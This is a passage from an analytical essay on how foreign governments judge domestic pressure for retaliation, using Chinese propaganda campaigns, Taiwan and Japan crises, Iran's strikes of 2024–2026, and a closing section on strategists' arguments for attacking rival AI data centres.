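| Soviet Union, 1968–69 | Sharply rising | Fought Soviet troops on the border |
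| Vietnam, 1978–79 | Rose to the strongest phrases | Invaded |
| Taiwan, 1991 | Mostly political, with no talk of military intervention | Did not use force |
| Taiwan, 1995–96 | High-level from the start | Fired missiles into nearby waters |
| Taiwan, 1999 | The sharpest since the Cold War | Held exercises but did not attack |
| Taiwan, 2003–04 | Low-level at first, then rising | Did not use force |

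War or border fighting followed in four of the nine crises. The 1999 crisis is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that official language predicts war. In July, Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations. Senior Chinese generals promised to crush any attempt to split the country, and *People's Daily* published six commentator articles on the dispute between 7 and 16 September. The warnings almost stopped after a motion to give Taiwan a seat at the United Nations failed and President Clinton assured China's leader, Jiang Zemin, that American policy on Taiwan had not changed.

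China may never have meant to attack, or it might have attacked if it had not received those assurances, so we can't simply call this a false alarm. A bluff and a successful threat look the same in the public record unless the archives are later opened, as Nazi Germany's were.

Nine crises also can't give a reliable rate. Godwin and Miller chose them because the warnings were prominent, and there doesn't seem to be a count of every time the phrases appeared. Such a count would probably include many more cases in which nothing happened, because the milder phrases often appear in low-level commentary. Godwin and Miller advise analysts to look at the source's rank rather than the phrase. "Playing with fire" in a government statement should worry a foreign government more than "forced to counterattack" in a signed opinion column.

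A lack of authoritative warnings may be more informative than their presence. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China will start a major military action, and that such warnings come before 95% of major actions but also appear in 30% of disputes that end without major action. The chance rises to 26% if the warnings appear and falls below 1% if they don't. Godwin and Miller think China is almost certain to issue warnings before using force against the United States. They found the warnings less systematic before smaller military actions, so silence would be less reassuring about a single missile or a clash at sea.

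The old pattern might not apply after an attack on China. In most of these crises, China was trying to stop an opponent from doing something or to make it reverse course. Once a missile has landed, it is too late to deter that attack, and Chinese leaders who want to retaliate may prefer surprise. The first authoritative statement could then be an announcement that retaliation has already begun.

### Campaigns to rouse the public and campaigns to calm it

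A fierce press campaign may also mean that the government has decided not to fight. Frances Yaping Wang (2018) argues in *The Dog that Barks* that a government uses such campaigns when its policy differs from public opinion.

When leaders plan a hard line and the public is more peaceful than they are, they may publish furious articles to win support for a risky policy. Wang calls this a mobilisation campaign. Leaders who want a peaceful settlement may also publish furious articles if the public is angrier than they are, but they do so to calm people down, which she calls a pacification campaign. People who see their own anger reflected in the newspapers are less likely to accuse the government of weakness, and they can express that anger by joining in. When policy and opinion already agree, the government has little need for either campaign.

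In her dissertation, Wang compared these predictions with 19 Chinese diplomatic crises over territory and found strong support for them. She later tested the argument on 21 crises. Her main example of mobilisation is the same war with Vietnam, which Wang (2024) reconstructs from archives and historical data. The editorials that Godwin and Miller treat as warnings to Vietnam would also have helped prepare Chinese readers for war.

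Her main example of pacification is the South China Sea ruling of July 2016, when a tribunal rejected much of China's claim in a case the Philippines had brought. Chinese media attacked the ruling for weeks, and one senior diplomat called it waste paper. But China did not use force against the Philippines, so a foreign analyst who read the coverage as preparation for a fight would have been wrong. The new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, visited Beijing in October, and the two governments agreed to resume talks.

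In *The Art of Persuasion*, Wang (2025) argues that the two kinds of campaign differ mainly in whether the public is more or less hawkish than the government's policy, rather than in their wording. She uses this to explain why the state plays up some disputes and plays down others. According to the contents listed by the bookseller Abbey's, the book also compares the text of the two kinds of campaign and tabulates the fifty most frequent words in each.

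The theory implies other differences an analyst could check during a crisis. A campaign meant to calm people should start after they have become angry, whereas one meant to rouse them may start when few have heard of the dispute. Articles that prepare people for a fight have to explain why it justifies deaths and hardship, while articles that calm them can say that the government has already responded well. Officials who want calm can also be expected to stop people from acting on the rhetoric. In 2016, state media rebuked the people who picketed KFC, which fits Wang's reading of that case.

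These signs are less useful after an attack, because the public will be angry before any media campaign starts, and even leaders who want to fight will praise the government's competence. The best remaining sign may be whether authoritative commentary describes the response as finished. Leaders can stop more easily after an editorial announces that the enemy has been severely punished than after one that asks the public to prepare for a long struggle.

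Wang's theory depends on what the public thinks and what the leaders want, both of which are very hard for outsiders to observe. A historian can infer what the leaders wanted from what they eventually did. But the test becomes partly circular if the historian uses the outcome to decide that the leaders were moderate, and then counts the case as evidence that harsh words accompanied moderate aims. An analyst in the middle of a crisis can't infer the leaders' aims this way because the outcome isn't known yet. Wang's book includes appendices on borderline campaigns and on cases that don't fit the theory.

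One campaign may also serve several purposes. Chubb and Wang (2023), in *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, return to the 2016 ruling and consider whether such campaigns aim to mobilise, threaten, divert or pacify. They criticise earlier research for focusing on regime stability and neglecting other possible aims, such as mobilising the government's allies at home and sending signals abroad. If a single article can calm Chinese readers and frighten Filipino ones, it may be impossible to say which kind of campaign it belongs to.

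Governments can also act aggressively without a media campaign. Wang's "non-barking dog" cases include the 2014 crisis, when China moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam claims, and Chinese and Vietnamese ships rammed each other. Chinese newspapers were quiet, so an analyst reading them would have learned little about what was happening at sea.

A pacification campaign is mixed evidence about whether public pressure is forcing leaders to retaliate. It suggests that the leaders are worried about public anger, so there may be some domestic pressure. But it also suggests that they think they can satisfy people with words, and leaders who can do that are not forced to retaliate.

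### Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

In the summer of 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, planned to visit Taiwan. Sinocism's *China's Political Discourse August* reports that on 27 July Hu Xijin predicted an unprecedented crisis in the Taiwan Strait. He and other nationalists, some with official or semi-official backgrounds, suggested that the Chinese military would stop her, even by shooting down her plane. Censors normally control discussion of Taiwan strictly, so they must have chosen to leave much of this up or been slow to remove it.

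Officials used milder language, and no government statement threatened the plane. On 28 July Xi Jinping told President Biden that those who play with fire would perish by it, and the defence ministry had said that the army would not sit idly by. Xi's position gave his warning the highest authority, but both phrases come from the lower part of Godwin and Miller's list.

Pelosi landed safely on the evening of 2 August. Human Rights Watch's *Beijing Eats Bitter Fruit of its Own Propaganda* (2022) describes a Weibo video of a man smashing chairs because she had been allowed to get off the plane. Another user had been ready to celebrate taking Taiwan by force, according to South China Morning Post's *Pelosi, Taiwan and the perils of Chinese nationalism*. People had expected more than angry words because state media and commentators had spent days raising their hopes.

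The government dealt with the disappointment in several ways:

- It announced military drills around Taiwan on the night Pelosi landed, and held four days of live firing from 4 August. It then announced more.
- It suspended some Taiwanese imports, sanctioned Pelosi and cut off several channels of communication with the United States.
- Censors deleted posts that called the response too weak, as Axios' *Nationalism rules China's internet during Taiwan tensions* (2022) reported, citing the *Financial Times*.
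- State media began to present the drills as a powerful answer. Koetse, in *The social media spectacle of China's Taiwan military exercises*, dates this change to 3 August.

Some bloggers turned on Hu. One of them, Ren Yi, who writes as "Chairman Rabbit", argued that China's actions had matched what the government had said but not what Hu had predicted, Egypt Independent reported. The argument was convenient for the government, which had let Hu make his predictions, but it was also correct. An analyst who followed only the authoritative statements would have expected a serious military display rather than the attack on an American aircraft that Hu's predictions suggested.

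Koetse observed at the time, in *China 'Strikes Back'*, that frustration gave way to pride once the drills began. DFRLab's *How Chinese social media reacted to Nancy Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022) found that interest on Weibo soared before the visit and then faded as users tired of the news. Xu (2024), in *China's Policy Response to Nancy Pelosi's Visit to Taiwan*, contrasts the surge of popular nationalism with the government's much softer response. In October 2022, the party gave Xi a third term as its leader.

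The angry posts could not have caused the first round of drills, because the government announced the drills within about an hour of the landing and must have planned them earlier. It may have planned them partly because it foresaw the anger, but it may equally have wanted to frighten Taiwan or practise a blockade, and large drills served all of these purposes.

This case is good evidence that a government that controls the media can disappoint nationalists and recover within a week. It also agrees with Weiss and Dafoe's finding that people approve of tough but vague talk even when little follows. But nobody had attacked China. The government could answer the insult of a speaker's visit with military exercises, but people who had lost relatives in a missile strike might be harder to satisfy.

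### The dispute with Japan since November 2025

China's government has long been harsh towards Japan. After Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan in November 2025, the most violent language came from a fairly junior official, China's consul general in Osaka, who wrote on social media about cutting off a "dirty neck" and then deleted the post. The foreign ministry soon accused Takaichi of playing with fire, and the defence ministry said Japanese forces would suffer a crushing defeat if they intervened. Later that month, China told the United Nations that it would use its right of self-defence if Japan intervened militarily in the Taiwan Strait.

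The wording was severe but conditional. China was threatening to fight if Japan joined a war over Taiwan, not because a prime minister had talked about one. An analyst who counted threatening phrases could easily have missed that condition.

China imposed economic measures immediately. Besides the travel warnings and flight cuts, it stopped buying Japanese seafood, and in January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses. China also applied military pressure. In December 2025, Japan said that Chinese fighters had locked their radar on Japanese aircraft near Okinawa. *Forecasting the use of force* (Wong 2026) describes the sequence as sharp condemnation followed by economic and military actions.

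The streets stayed quiet throughout, so harsh official language was no sign that the government wanted crowds.

By August 2026 the complaints had reached the top of the official ranking, since Xi himself was raising Japanese rearmament with foreign leaders. The *Global Times* editorial of early December 2026 about the demonstration at the Chinese embassy in Tokyo ranked much lower. It also appeared on the *People's Daily* website, and a reader who saw it only there might have mistaken it for a *People's Daily* editorial.

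Neither of Wang's two kinds of campaign fits this dispute very well. Most Chinese people already viewed Japan unfavourably, so the government hardly needed to stir up hostility. It also wasn't clearly trying to calm people while it made peace, because it kept up the economic pressure and was still complaining more than a year later. The campaign seems more likely to be aimed at Japan, and at other countries that might say something similar about Taiwan.

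*China's Rage Machine*, an opinion piece by Yu, offers another explanation for loud Chinese rhetoric in general. Yu argues that the party's outrage is a symptom of constraint by other countries' power, not by public opinion, and that it gets louder as the party's position weakens. This idea would be hard to test unless he also said what language a confident China would use.

Harsh language in November 2025 was a good predictor of prolonged economic punishment, but it would have been a poor predictor of war. Wong suggests that such rhetoric makes it harder for Chinese leaders to compromise because it raises the domestic audience costs of doing so. That is possible, but their persistence doesn't prove it, since they may simply want Takaichi to withdraw her remarks and think that pressure will eventually work.

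### Measuring tone by computer

A program can process every article in *People's Daily*, so analysts don't consider only the warnings that came before wars. Wong measured vague threats against Taiwan, which warn of bad consequences without naming an action or a date. He started with the Chinese word for "consequences" and two variants. Software trained on more than two million *People's Daily* articles then found words that appear in similar contexts. After removing duplicates, Wong had 1,160 candidates, from which he and two assistants chose 19 phrases.

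An article's score is the percentage of its words that belong to these phrases. Wong scored 1,111 articles about Taiwan from 2016 to 2022 and averaged the scores for each day, giving days without a relevant article a zero. He then compared these averages with a database that uses news reports to record hostile acts between states. He counted only events in the most severe category, which covers the use of force.

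A one-point rise in the score was associated with 2.7 times the odds of escalation the next day. The result held under several changes to the method, including adjusting for whether China had escalated the day before. Wong concludes that threats in *People's Daily* are more than bluster.

He also checked the phrases in four ways, including a placebo test and a comparison with hand-coded articles. These checks make it fairly likely that the score measures threatening language. There are more doubts about the database. China did not go to war with Taiwan between 2016 and 2022, so the events the database recorded as force must have been lesser acts, such as military exercises, or mistakes. The study therefore shows that threats tend to come before pressure on Taiwan, which is useful to know, but it does not show that they can forecast an attack.

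Escalation may still be unlikely even when its odds are 2.7 times as high. Wong doesn't report how often a high score was followed by no escalation. But if China escalated on 2% of ordinary days, for example, the odds would be 2 to 98. Multiplying them by 2.7 gives 5.4 to 98, a chance of about 5%, so an analyst who raised the alarm at every such score would be wrong about 19 times out of 20. A full point is also a large rise, since the most threatening article in the period scored only 2.06.

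A high score and a military exercise may have the same cause. As Pelosi's visit approached, it would have been natural for the newspaper to print more threats and for the army to prepare its drills. The score could still help forecast the drills, but anyone following the news would already have expected trouble. A better test would be whether the score improves experienced analysts' forecasts and gives them more than a day's notice.

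Wong's results don't refute Wang's argument either. Wong looked at one newspaper and one dispute, over seven years in which China was increasing pressure on Taiwan. If the public wanted that pressure, there was no gap between opinion and policy for the government to close. Wong suggests that lower-ranking outlets may bluster more than *People's Daily* because the leaders' reputation doesn't depend on them. This could be checked by calculating the same score for the *Global Times*.

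For a crisis that begins with an attack, the program would need examples of how Chinese media behave after one. There are very few, and the 1999 embassy bombing was more than 25 years ago. An analyst would probably learn more by reading the first few *People's Daily* editorials closely, as George's analysts did, and asking what each one prepares readers to accept.

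## How well foreign governments have read these signs

George could check the wartime inferences about Germany because the Allies captured German records. Nobody outside Beijing or Tehran has similar records of what leaders there said to one another in recent crises. Researchers studying how well foreign governments judge domestic pressure therefore have to rely on surveys, leaked forecasts and what happened next.

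### Why accuracy is hard to score

Suppose an adviser says that domestic pressure leaves a country's leaders little choice but to retaliate. If they retaliate, the adviser may have been right, but the leaders may also have thought retaliation was just or wanted to deter the next attack. If they hold back, the adviser may have imagined the pressure, or the leaders may have felt it and decided to put up with it.

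In an invented example, a country suffers 100 attacks. After 20 of them, domestic pressure forces its leaders to retaliate. After the other 80 they could safely hold back, but they choose to retaliate after 48 of them. An adviser who predicts every time that the leaders will be forced to retaliate is right about the outcome in 68 cases but about the reason in only 20. A government that scored its advisers by outcomes would rate this one fairly highly. It might then try to end a crisis by helping the other side's leaders save face at home, when they were retaliating to deter future attacks and didn't need the help.

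A correct warning can also look like a false alarm, because a government that expects severe retaliation may call off its attack or quickly offer compensation. Other forecasts, such as a statement that retaliation "could" follow, are too vague to be proved wrong.

A fair test would need three things:

1. A forecast that someone recorded before the outcome, precise enough to be wrong.
2. The reason for it, such as public anger, pressure from commanders or a wish to deter.
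3. Later evidence of what the leaders feared, such as minutes of their meetings or private letters.

The test would also have to include failed forecasts, which officials are less keen to publish. Hardly any case meets all of these conditions. Even Weiss's account of the 1999 and 2001 crises relies largely on later recollections.

### What foreigners make of Chinese anger

Chubb studied how people interpret the signs, which he could measure without knowing what Chinese leaders wanted. His Asia Society report describes an online experiment in the summer of 2022 with 10,852 people in 11 countries, including India, Kazakhstan, Japan and New Zealand.

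Respondents first read about a secret crisis. In most versions, ships from China and the respondent's country had collided in disputed waters. In the versions for India and Kazakhstan, border patrols had clashed. China wanted to arrest the other country's commander and privately threatened force and economic punishment. Respondents estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely China was to use force, to impose economic punishment and to back down. They answered again after learning that Beijing had made the crisis public. Some read about a threatening official statement, some about calls for war on the Chinese internet, and others about mass street protests.

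After the news, 43% raised their estimate of China's resolve and 39% lowered it. More people lowered their estimate of its resolve to use force than raised it. But publicity made China's economic threats more believable overall, and it convinced people that China would not back down.

The three kinds of publicity had different effects. Many respondents who saw the official statement thought China was bluffing about using force. Online calls for war were more convincing, except in Vietnam, where people may know from experience how a communist party manages such talk. Protests helped persuade people that China would not back down, as Weiss's theory predicts, but did the least of the three to persuade them that it would escalate. Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans seemed to think that protests let people vent their anger and so made force less likely.

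People who read China's intentions in the same way still differed over how to respond. Australians and Vietnamese both became less likely to expect China to use force, but support for a strong military response rose among Australians and fell among Vietnamese. Across the whole sample, nearly 20% became more supportive of sending military reinforcements and 17% became less supportive. Chubb concludes that publicity provokes foreigners more than it deters them, which is probably right for some countries, but the overall difference is small.

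Some of the changes may also be noise, since people who answer the same question twice on a 100-point scale often give slightly different numbers. Every respondent received one of the three pieces of news, so there was no comparison group to show how much the answers would have shifted without the news.

People's feelings about China were linked to how resolved they thought it was, even before Beijing went public. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, analysed 13,051 answers to the secret stage of the same scenario. On average, people with cold feelings towards China put the chance that it would use force at 68% and the chance that it would back down at 41%, compared with 61% and 55% among those with warm feelings. The difference between these groups was at least as large as the difference between people who thought China militarily strong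 and people who didn't. The data can't show whether dislike makes China seem more resolved or whether people dislike China because it seems resolved.

Chubb's second survey bears more directly on how governments read the signs, because governments listen to specialists more than to the public. In late 2023 and early 2024, Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts (analysts, former officials and policy advisers) in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Taiwan. After Beijing went public in the scenario, they rated it substantially more likely that China would use force, that it would punish their country economically and that it would refuse to back down. The publicity also moved them more towards a military response and standing firm than towards caution.

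Once the crisis was public, experts in the United States, Britain and Australia were more likely than those in the six Asian countries to raise their estimates of China's resolve. American experts had at first been the most confident that China would back down, so their estimates may simply have had more room to rise. Experts who spoke Chinese felt warmer towards China but favoured tougher policies, though they seemed less likely than other experts to be provoked by publicity.

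The experts took Chinese public opinion much more seriously than ordinary citizens had. That could mean they understood it better, or that they had all read the same theories about why public anger is a believable signal. The surveys can't show which is true, because the crisis was hypothetical and nobody can know what China would have done. Real disputes give the experts only limited support. In 2017, for example, China publicised its standoff with India, and both sides pulled back.

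### Iran's reply to the Damascus strike

Iran is a harder test, because the attacks were real and some of the forecasts have leaked. On 1 April 2024, Israel bombed Iran's embassy complex in Damascus and killed seven Iranian officers, three of them generals. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Miscalculation leads to escalation as Israel and Iran clash* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, describes internal Israeli records from before the strike. The records listed the responses Israel expected, including small attacks by Iran's allies and a small attack by Iran itself.

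After the strike, Israel's military and intelligence services expected Iran to launch no more than ten surface-to-surface missiles. A few days before Iran attacked, they raised their estimate to between 60 and 70. On the night of 13 April, Iran launched 110 ballistic missiles, 185 drones and about three dozen cruise missiles. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them, and the rest did minor damage to one air base.

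Officials were much better at predicting when and where Iran would strike. American officials told news outlets the exact time they expected the attack, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Israel knew enough about the targets to evacuate families from some air bases. But officials made these predictions after Iran had begun to prepare, too late to affect Israel's decision to bomb Damascus.

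Israel probably expected so little retaliation because Iran had usually left earlier strikes on its officers in Syria unanswered, though the published accounts don't give a reason. Mairav Zonszein of the International Crisis Group, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Strike, counterstrike*, blamed both the intelligence services and the politicians for failing to see that a consular building was different.

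Domestic pressure is one possible explanation for the retaliation. According to an opinion piece in The Canberra Times, doing nothing would have made Iran's leaders look weak to regional observers and to their own people. Only the fear of looking weak to their own people counts as domestic pressure. If public anger over dead officers had been enough to force a response, earlier killings should have forced one too. The location and the generals' rank may have made the public angrier this time, but they also gave Iran a stronger reason to deter another attack like it.

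Iran's next actions suggest that its leaders had some freedom. They waited 12 days and told Oman's foreign minister that they had to strike back but would keep the attack contained. After the barrage, they warned that they would hit harder if Israel responded. Israel is believed to have struck near Isfahan on 19 April, but Iranian officials played down the strike and did not retaliate. The Arab Gulf States Institute credits both sides with restraint, which the United States had encouraged.

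If breaking a public threat had been very dangerous at home, Iran's leaders would have found it hard to leave the Israeli strike unanswered. But the strike did little visible damage, which made it easier to pretend it had hardly happened. They also waited two months after the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh was killed in Tehran that July, and attacked Israel only after it had killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Iran's ally Hezbollah.

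### The limited reply of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and Iran replied with hundreds of missiles and drones. American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites on 22 June. The next day Iran fired at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, but indicated that it was ready to step back (Rising, Gambrell and Lidman, 2025). American officials said nobody was hurt. The New York Times reported that Iranian officials had warned Qatar beforehand, according to TRT World's *Iran gave prior warning to Qatar before attacking US base*. President Trump announced a ceasefire that evening.

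There seems to be no published American forecast, made before the bombing, of how Iran would reply and why. The armed forces had moved about 40 aircraft off Al Udeid by 20 June, so they evidently thought the base might be a target. That was sensible preparation, but it isn't evidence of what they thought Iran's leaders feared at home.

*Qatar's Missile Strike Was a 'Performative Attack'*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy think tank, argues that Iran's missile strike let its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, save face with hardliners while signalling that he didn't want a wider war. If so, domestic pressure may explain why Iran fired at all, but it can't have been very strong if firing missiles at a base that had been warned satisfied it. Iran could also have wanted to show other countries that it would answer an American attack, which a limited strike would have done too.

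Some of the known pressure was for restraint. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) cites reports that members of the elite, including some moderates, tried to make Khamenei accept a ceasefire or to sideline him, though it was unclear whether they influenced the outcome. An analyst who learned only that powerful Iranians were unhappy with their leader could therefore have predicted the wrong response.

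The government also feared the public, but apparently because it might revolt rather than because it might demand revenge. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Humiliation and Transformation* describes how provincial units of the Revolutionary Guards watched the population during the war for signs of a mass uprising. The authorities later arrested more than 20,000 people. They also promoted patriotic songs and a pre-Islamic legend about an archer, which suggests they were trying to win support they did not have. When former officials called for negotiation after the war, hardliners denounced them as traitors. So there was also pressure against compromise, though it did not prevent the ceasefire.

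Iran's mild response in June 2025 misled some people about what it would do next. In February 2026 Trump expected a quick war, and that response had reinforced his belief, according to a New York Times account summarised in The Times of Israel's *Top Trump aides told him PM’s prewar regime change forecast was ‘farcical’*. But Iran's leaders may have held back in 2025 because they expected to survive a limited war. If that was the reason, their restraint was no guide to how they would respond to an attempt to overthrow them.

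### The war that began in February 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented the case for war to Trump in the White House. American advisers and intelligence agencies were more pessimistic, according to The Times of Israel and to Landay, Stewart and Banco (2026), in *Trump was warned of likely Iranian retaliation on Gulf allies, sources say*. The main forecasts differed as follows:

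| Subject | Netanyahu's case | American assessments | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's government | Ripe for collapse | Unlikely to fall, even if its leaders died | It survived the attack |
| Strait of Hormuz | Iran would be too weak to block it | Iran would probably try to close it | Iran halted almost all shipping |
| Neighbouring countries | Iran would probably be unable to strike American assets there | Attacks on American outposts were likely, and on Gulf allies possible | Iran struck both, including airports and hotels |

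Netanyahu also said the missile programme could be destroyed in a few weeks. Nearly six weeks after the first strikes, Iran was still launching missiles every day.

The clearest American success was the forecast about Iran's government. The National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of American intelligence agencies, finished its assessment about a week before the war, The Times of Israel reported. The council concluded that neither limited air strikes nor a long campaign was likely to produce a new government, according to Fortune (2026). It expected officials to follow their plans for replacing Khamenei if he died. Israel and the United States killed him on 28 February, and his son succeeded him.

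Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had predicted that Iran's protest movement would revive and that the opposition could take power during intensive bombing. Ynet's *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short* reports that many American officials and Israeli military-intelligence analysts doubted this because they thought civilians were unlikely to rise up under attack. After three weeks, there had been no uprising. Officials put this down to fear of the security forces, according to i24NEWS.

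Asadzade (2026), in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, gives other reasons. Power was spread across the Revolutionary Guards, the clergy and other bodies, so the government did not depend on one man. Many people put safety before politics once bombs hit schools and hospitals. Trump's remark that Iran's map might change also stirred old fears of partition. Asadzade cites a young woman without a hijab who went to a pro-government rally because she feared that Iran would be occupied, even though security forces had beaten her at earlier protests.

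The sceptics were right that there would be no early uprising, but it is hard to say whether their reasons were right. Fear of bombs, the police and partition would all have kept people at home, and there is almost no opinion data from those weeks. Netanyahu's forecast had no deadline, so even on 10 March, when he told Iranians that the time to act was "fast approaching", he could say that the uprising was only late.

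Forecasters could predict Iran's retaliation from its strategic interests, without a theory about public opinion. At a Senate hearing on 18 March, intelligence chiefs confirmed that they had expected Iran to use the Strait of Hormuz as leverage, according to *Intelligence Officials Tell Senator King* (2026), from Senator Angus King's office. That motive fits what Iran did. Iranian officials repeatedly asked for reparations and sanctions relief as part of any lasting ceasefire, and disrupting a fifth of the world's oil supply gave them something to trade.

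Domestic pressure is a weak explanation for the retaliation. The attackers had killed the supreme leader and called on Iranians to take over their government, so the remaining leaders had strong reason to fight for their own survival. Some supporters surely wanted revenge, and commanders may have insisted on it. Pro-government rallies were held daily, but state networks had called people to them. No evidence published so far shows that leaders who preferred restraint gave in to demands for revenge.

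A later exchange also suggests that Iran's leaders could stop when it suited them. In June 2026, months into a shaky truce, Israel hit a major petrochemical plant and targets in Tehran, and Iran fired missiles towards Tel Aviv. According to Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026), Trump said that after two more rounds Iran sent word that it would stop if Israel did. Trump wanted to protect a deal he was negotiating, so he had a motive to make Iran sound cooperative. If he was right, Iran's leaders were ready to stop soon after a strike on their capital.

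### Whether secret intelligence fills the gaps

Optimists accept that posts and newspapers are poor evidence but think governments can get better evidence by recruiting officials, intercepting calls and asking the other side what it intends. The wars with Iran give this view some support. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the CIA reportedly located Khamenei precisely enough for the opening strike of the 2026 war. In April 2024, intelligence and diplomatic contacts gave Israel a good idea of Iran's targets and weapons.

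Finding a leader is easier than learning what the leader fears, though. Intelligence officers distinguish secrets, which somebody knows and a spy might steal, from mysteries, which nobody can know yet. The location of a missile launcher is a secret. How leaders will respond to an attack is often partly a mystery beforehand, because they haven't decided and don't know how their colleagues will behave. In 2024 Israel's estimates improved as Iran's plans took shape. On 22 March, when Israel's war cabinet approved the Damascus strike, no intercept could have revealed how many missiles Iran would eventually fire, unless Iran had already planned for exactly that attack.

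Intelligence can still help foreign governments judge what the elite wants. The Middle East Institute treats agreement among Iran's interim leaders, clerics and Revolutionary Guards as the most important thing for American agencies to track. A reliable source at their meetings could reveal that a president wants to stop but fears the generals, which counting angry posts could not. Such a source would be much less useful for judging public opinion, since Iranian officials don't know exactly what the public thinks either.

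Diplomatic messages both helped and misled foreign governments in 2024. Iran said through intermediaries that it would avoid civilian targets and limit its attack. It did aim mainly at military sites, but Israeli officials said that it was expanding its plans while sending these messages. Leaders may also exaggerate domestic pressure in private messages, as they may in public. An intercepted conversation between two ministers is better evidence, unless one of them expects foreigners to be listening or wants to frighten the other.

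Sceptics reply that better intelligence won't help if officials believe only what suits their plans, and they have strong evidence from the 2026 war. Trump's CIA director called Netanyahu's forecast of regime change "farcical", and Trump went to war two weeks later. After Iran struck the Gulf states, he said, "Nobody expected that." Sources told Landay and colleagues that intelligence officials had listed such attacks as possible, though not certain. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described how hard it would be to secure the Strait of Hormuz, Trump replied that Iran would give in before it came to that.

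RUSI also cites the administration's actions as evidence that it didn't expect a large regional response. If it had, it would probably have sent more missile defences to the Gulf and given priority to the Revolutionary Guards' small attack boats. The administration also didn't order diplomats to leave several embassies in the region until the strikes had begun, though this is weaker evidence because an earlier evacuation might have warned Iran that an attack was coming.

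But intelligence agencies don't always see more clearly than politicians. Mossad made the most optimistic forecast, while Israeli military intelligence had doubts. Trump may also have heard the warnings and decided that the war was worth the risk. According to The Times of Israel, he cared more about killing Khamenei and damaging Iran's forces than about an uprising, so the forecast he most needed to believe was that Iran couldn't do much damage in return.

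Chubb and colleagues' survey also counts against the idea that people always see what suits them. People who wanted closer alignment with China were more likely to expect it to back down than people who wanted a tougher policy, even though that expectation would make toughness seem safer. The respondents were ordinary citizens, so leaders who have already chosen war may think differently.

Attackers would tend to underestimate retaliation even if nobody engaged in wishful thinking. For example, five governments might face opponents whose retaliation would do 10 units of harm. Their advisers estimate 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 units, which is right on average. If each government attacks only when it expects less than 9, only the first two will attack, and both will suffer more harm than they expected. Historians who looked only at the attacks would find that every attacker had been too optimistic.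 They would miss the governments whose advisers overestimated the harm, because those governments did not attack.

The leaks may also make American intelligence look better than it was. Most of the people who described the prewar assessments were anonymous, and they spoke after the war had gone badly, when officials who had warned against it had reason to say so. Officials have little reason to leak a forecast that proved wrong. The White House wouldn't say whether Trump had received the National Intelligence Council's assessment. The Israeli records from March 2024 are more convincing in this respect, because they made the Israeli government look bad.

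Future forecasts may be less candid. In 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had set the nuclear programme back by months, not years as the administration claimed. The assessment leaked, and RUSI reports that the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job, apparently more for contradicting the administration than for the leak. Analysts who saw this may rank the most unwelcome possibility lower or leave it out.

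## Judging the pressure after a strike on AI facilities

No government appears to have attacked another country's data centres to stop it from building advanced AI. But some strategists expect such attacks, and an attacker would have to judge quickly whether the other side's leaders could hold back from retaliating despite pressure at home. The nearest evidence is China's reaction in September 2026 to an American think-tank report on such attacks, and Iran's strikes in March 2026 on American-owned data centres in the Gulf.

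### Why anyone would attack a data centre

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would alarm its rivals so much that they would sabotage the project. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the argument with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reached ASI. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about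 25%. Delaney notes that the same logic applies with the countries reversed.

His last step depends partly on domestic politics. Americans might see giving in as weak, he writes, and hawks might prevail. But a government could say it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. Chinese leaders could say the same after an attack, though it would be much less convincing if everyone had seen the data centre burn.

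Critics doubt that such attacks would stay limited. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim knows who launched it. With AI, nobody has agreed how much progress would justify an attack, and a victim might struggle to identify the attacker. It might also retaliate far more harshly than the attacker expected. They cite an American nuclear policy document from 2018 that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

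AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues, in reply to critics, that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and that its rivals therefore have strong reason to threaten sabotage. This explains why a government might attack, but not how the attacked country's leaders would fare at home if they did nothing.

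Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The report's summary recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The summary also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China develops it first, but doesn't mention bombing.

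The bombing option comes from reporting on the full text and on Stokes's remarks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the observation that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and Stokes's view that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes spoke at an online event on 3 September. Guancha, a nationalist Shanghai news site relying on a *South China Morning Post* article, reported that he said American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

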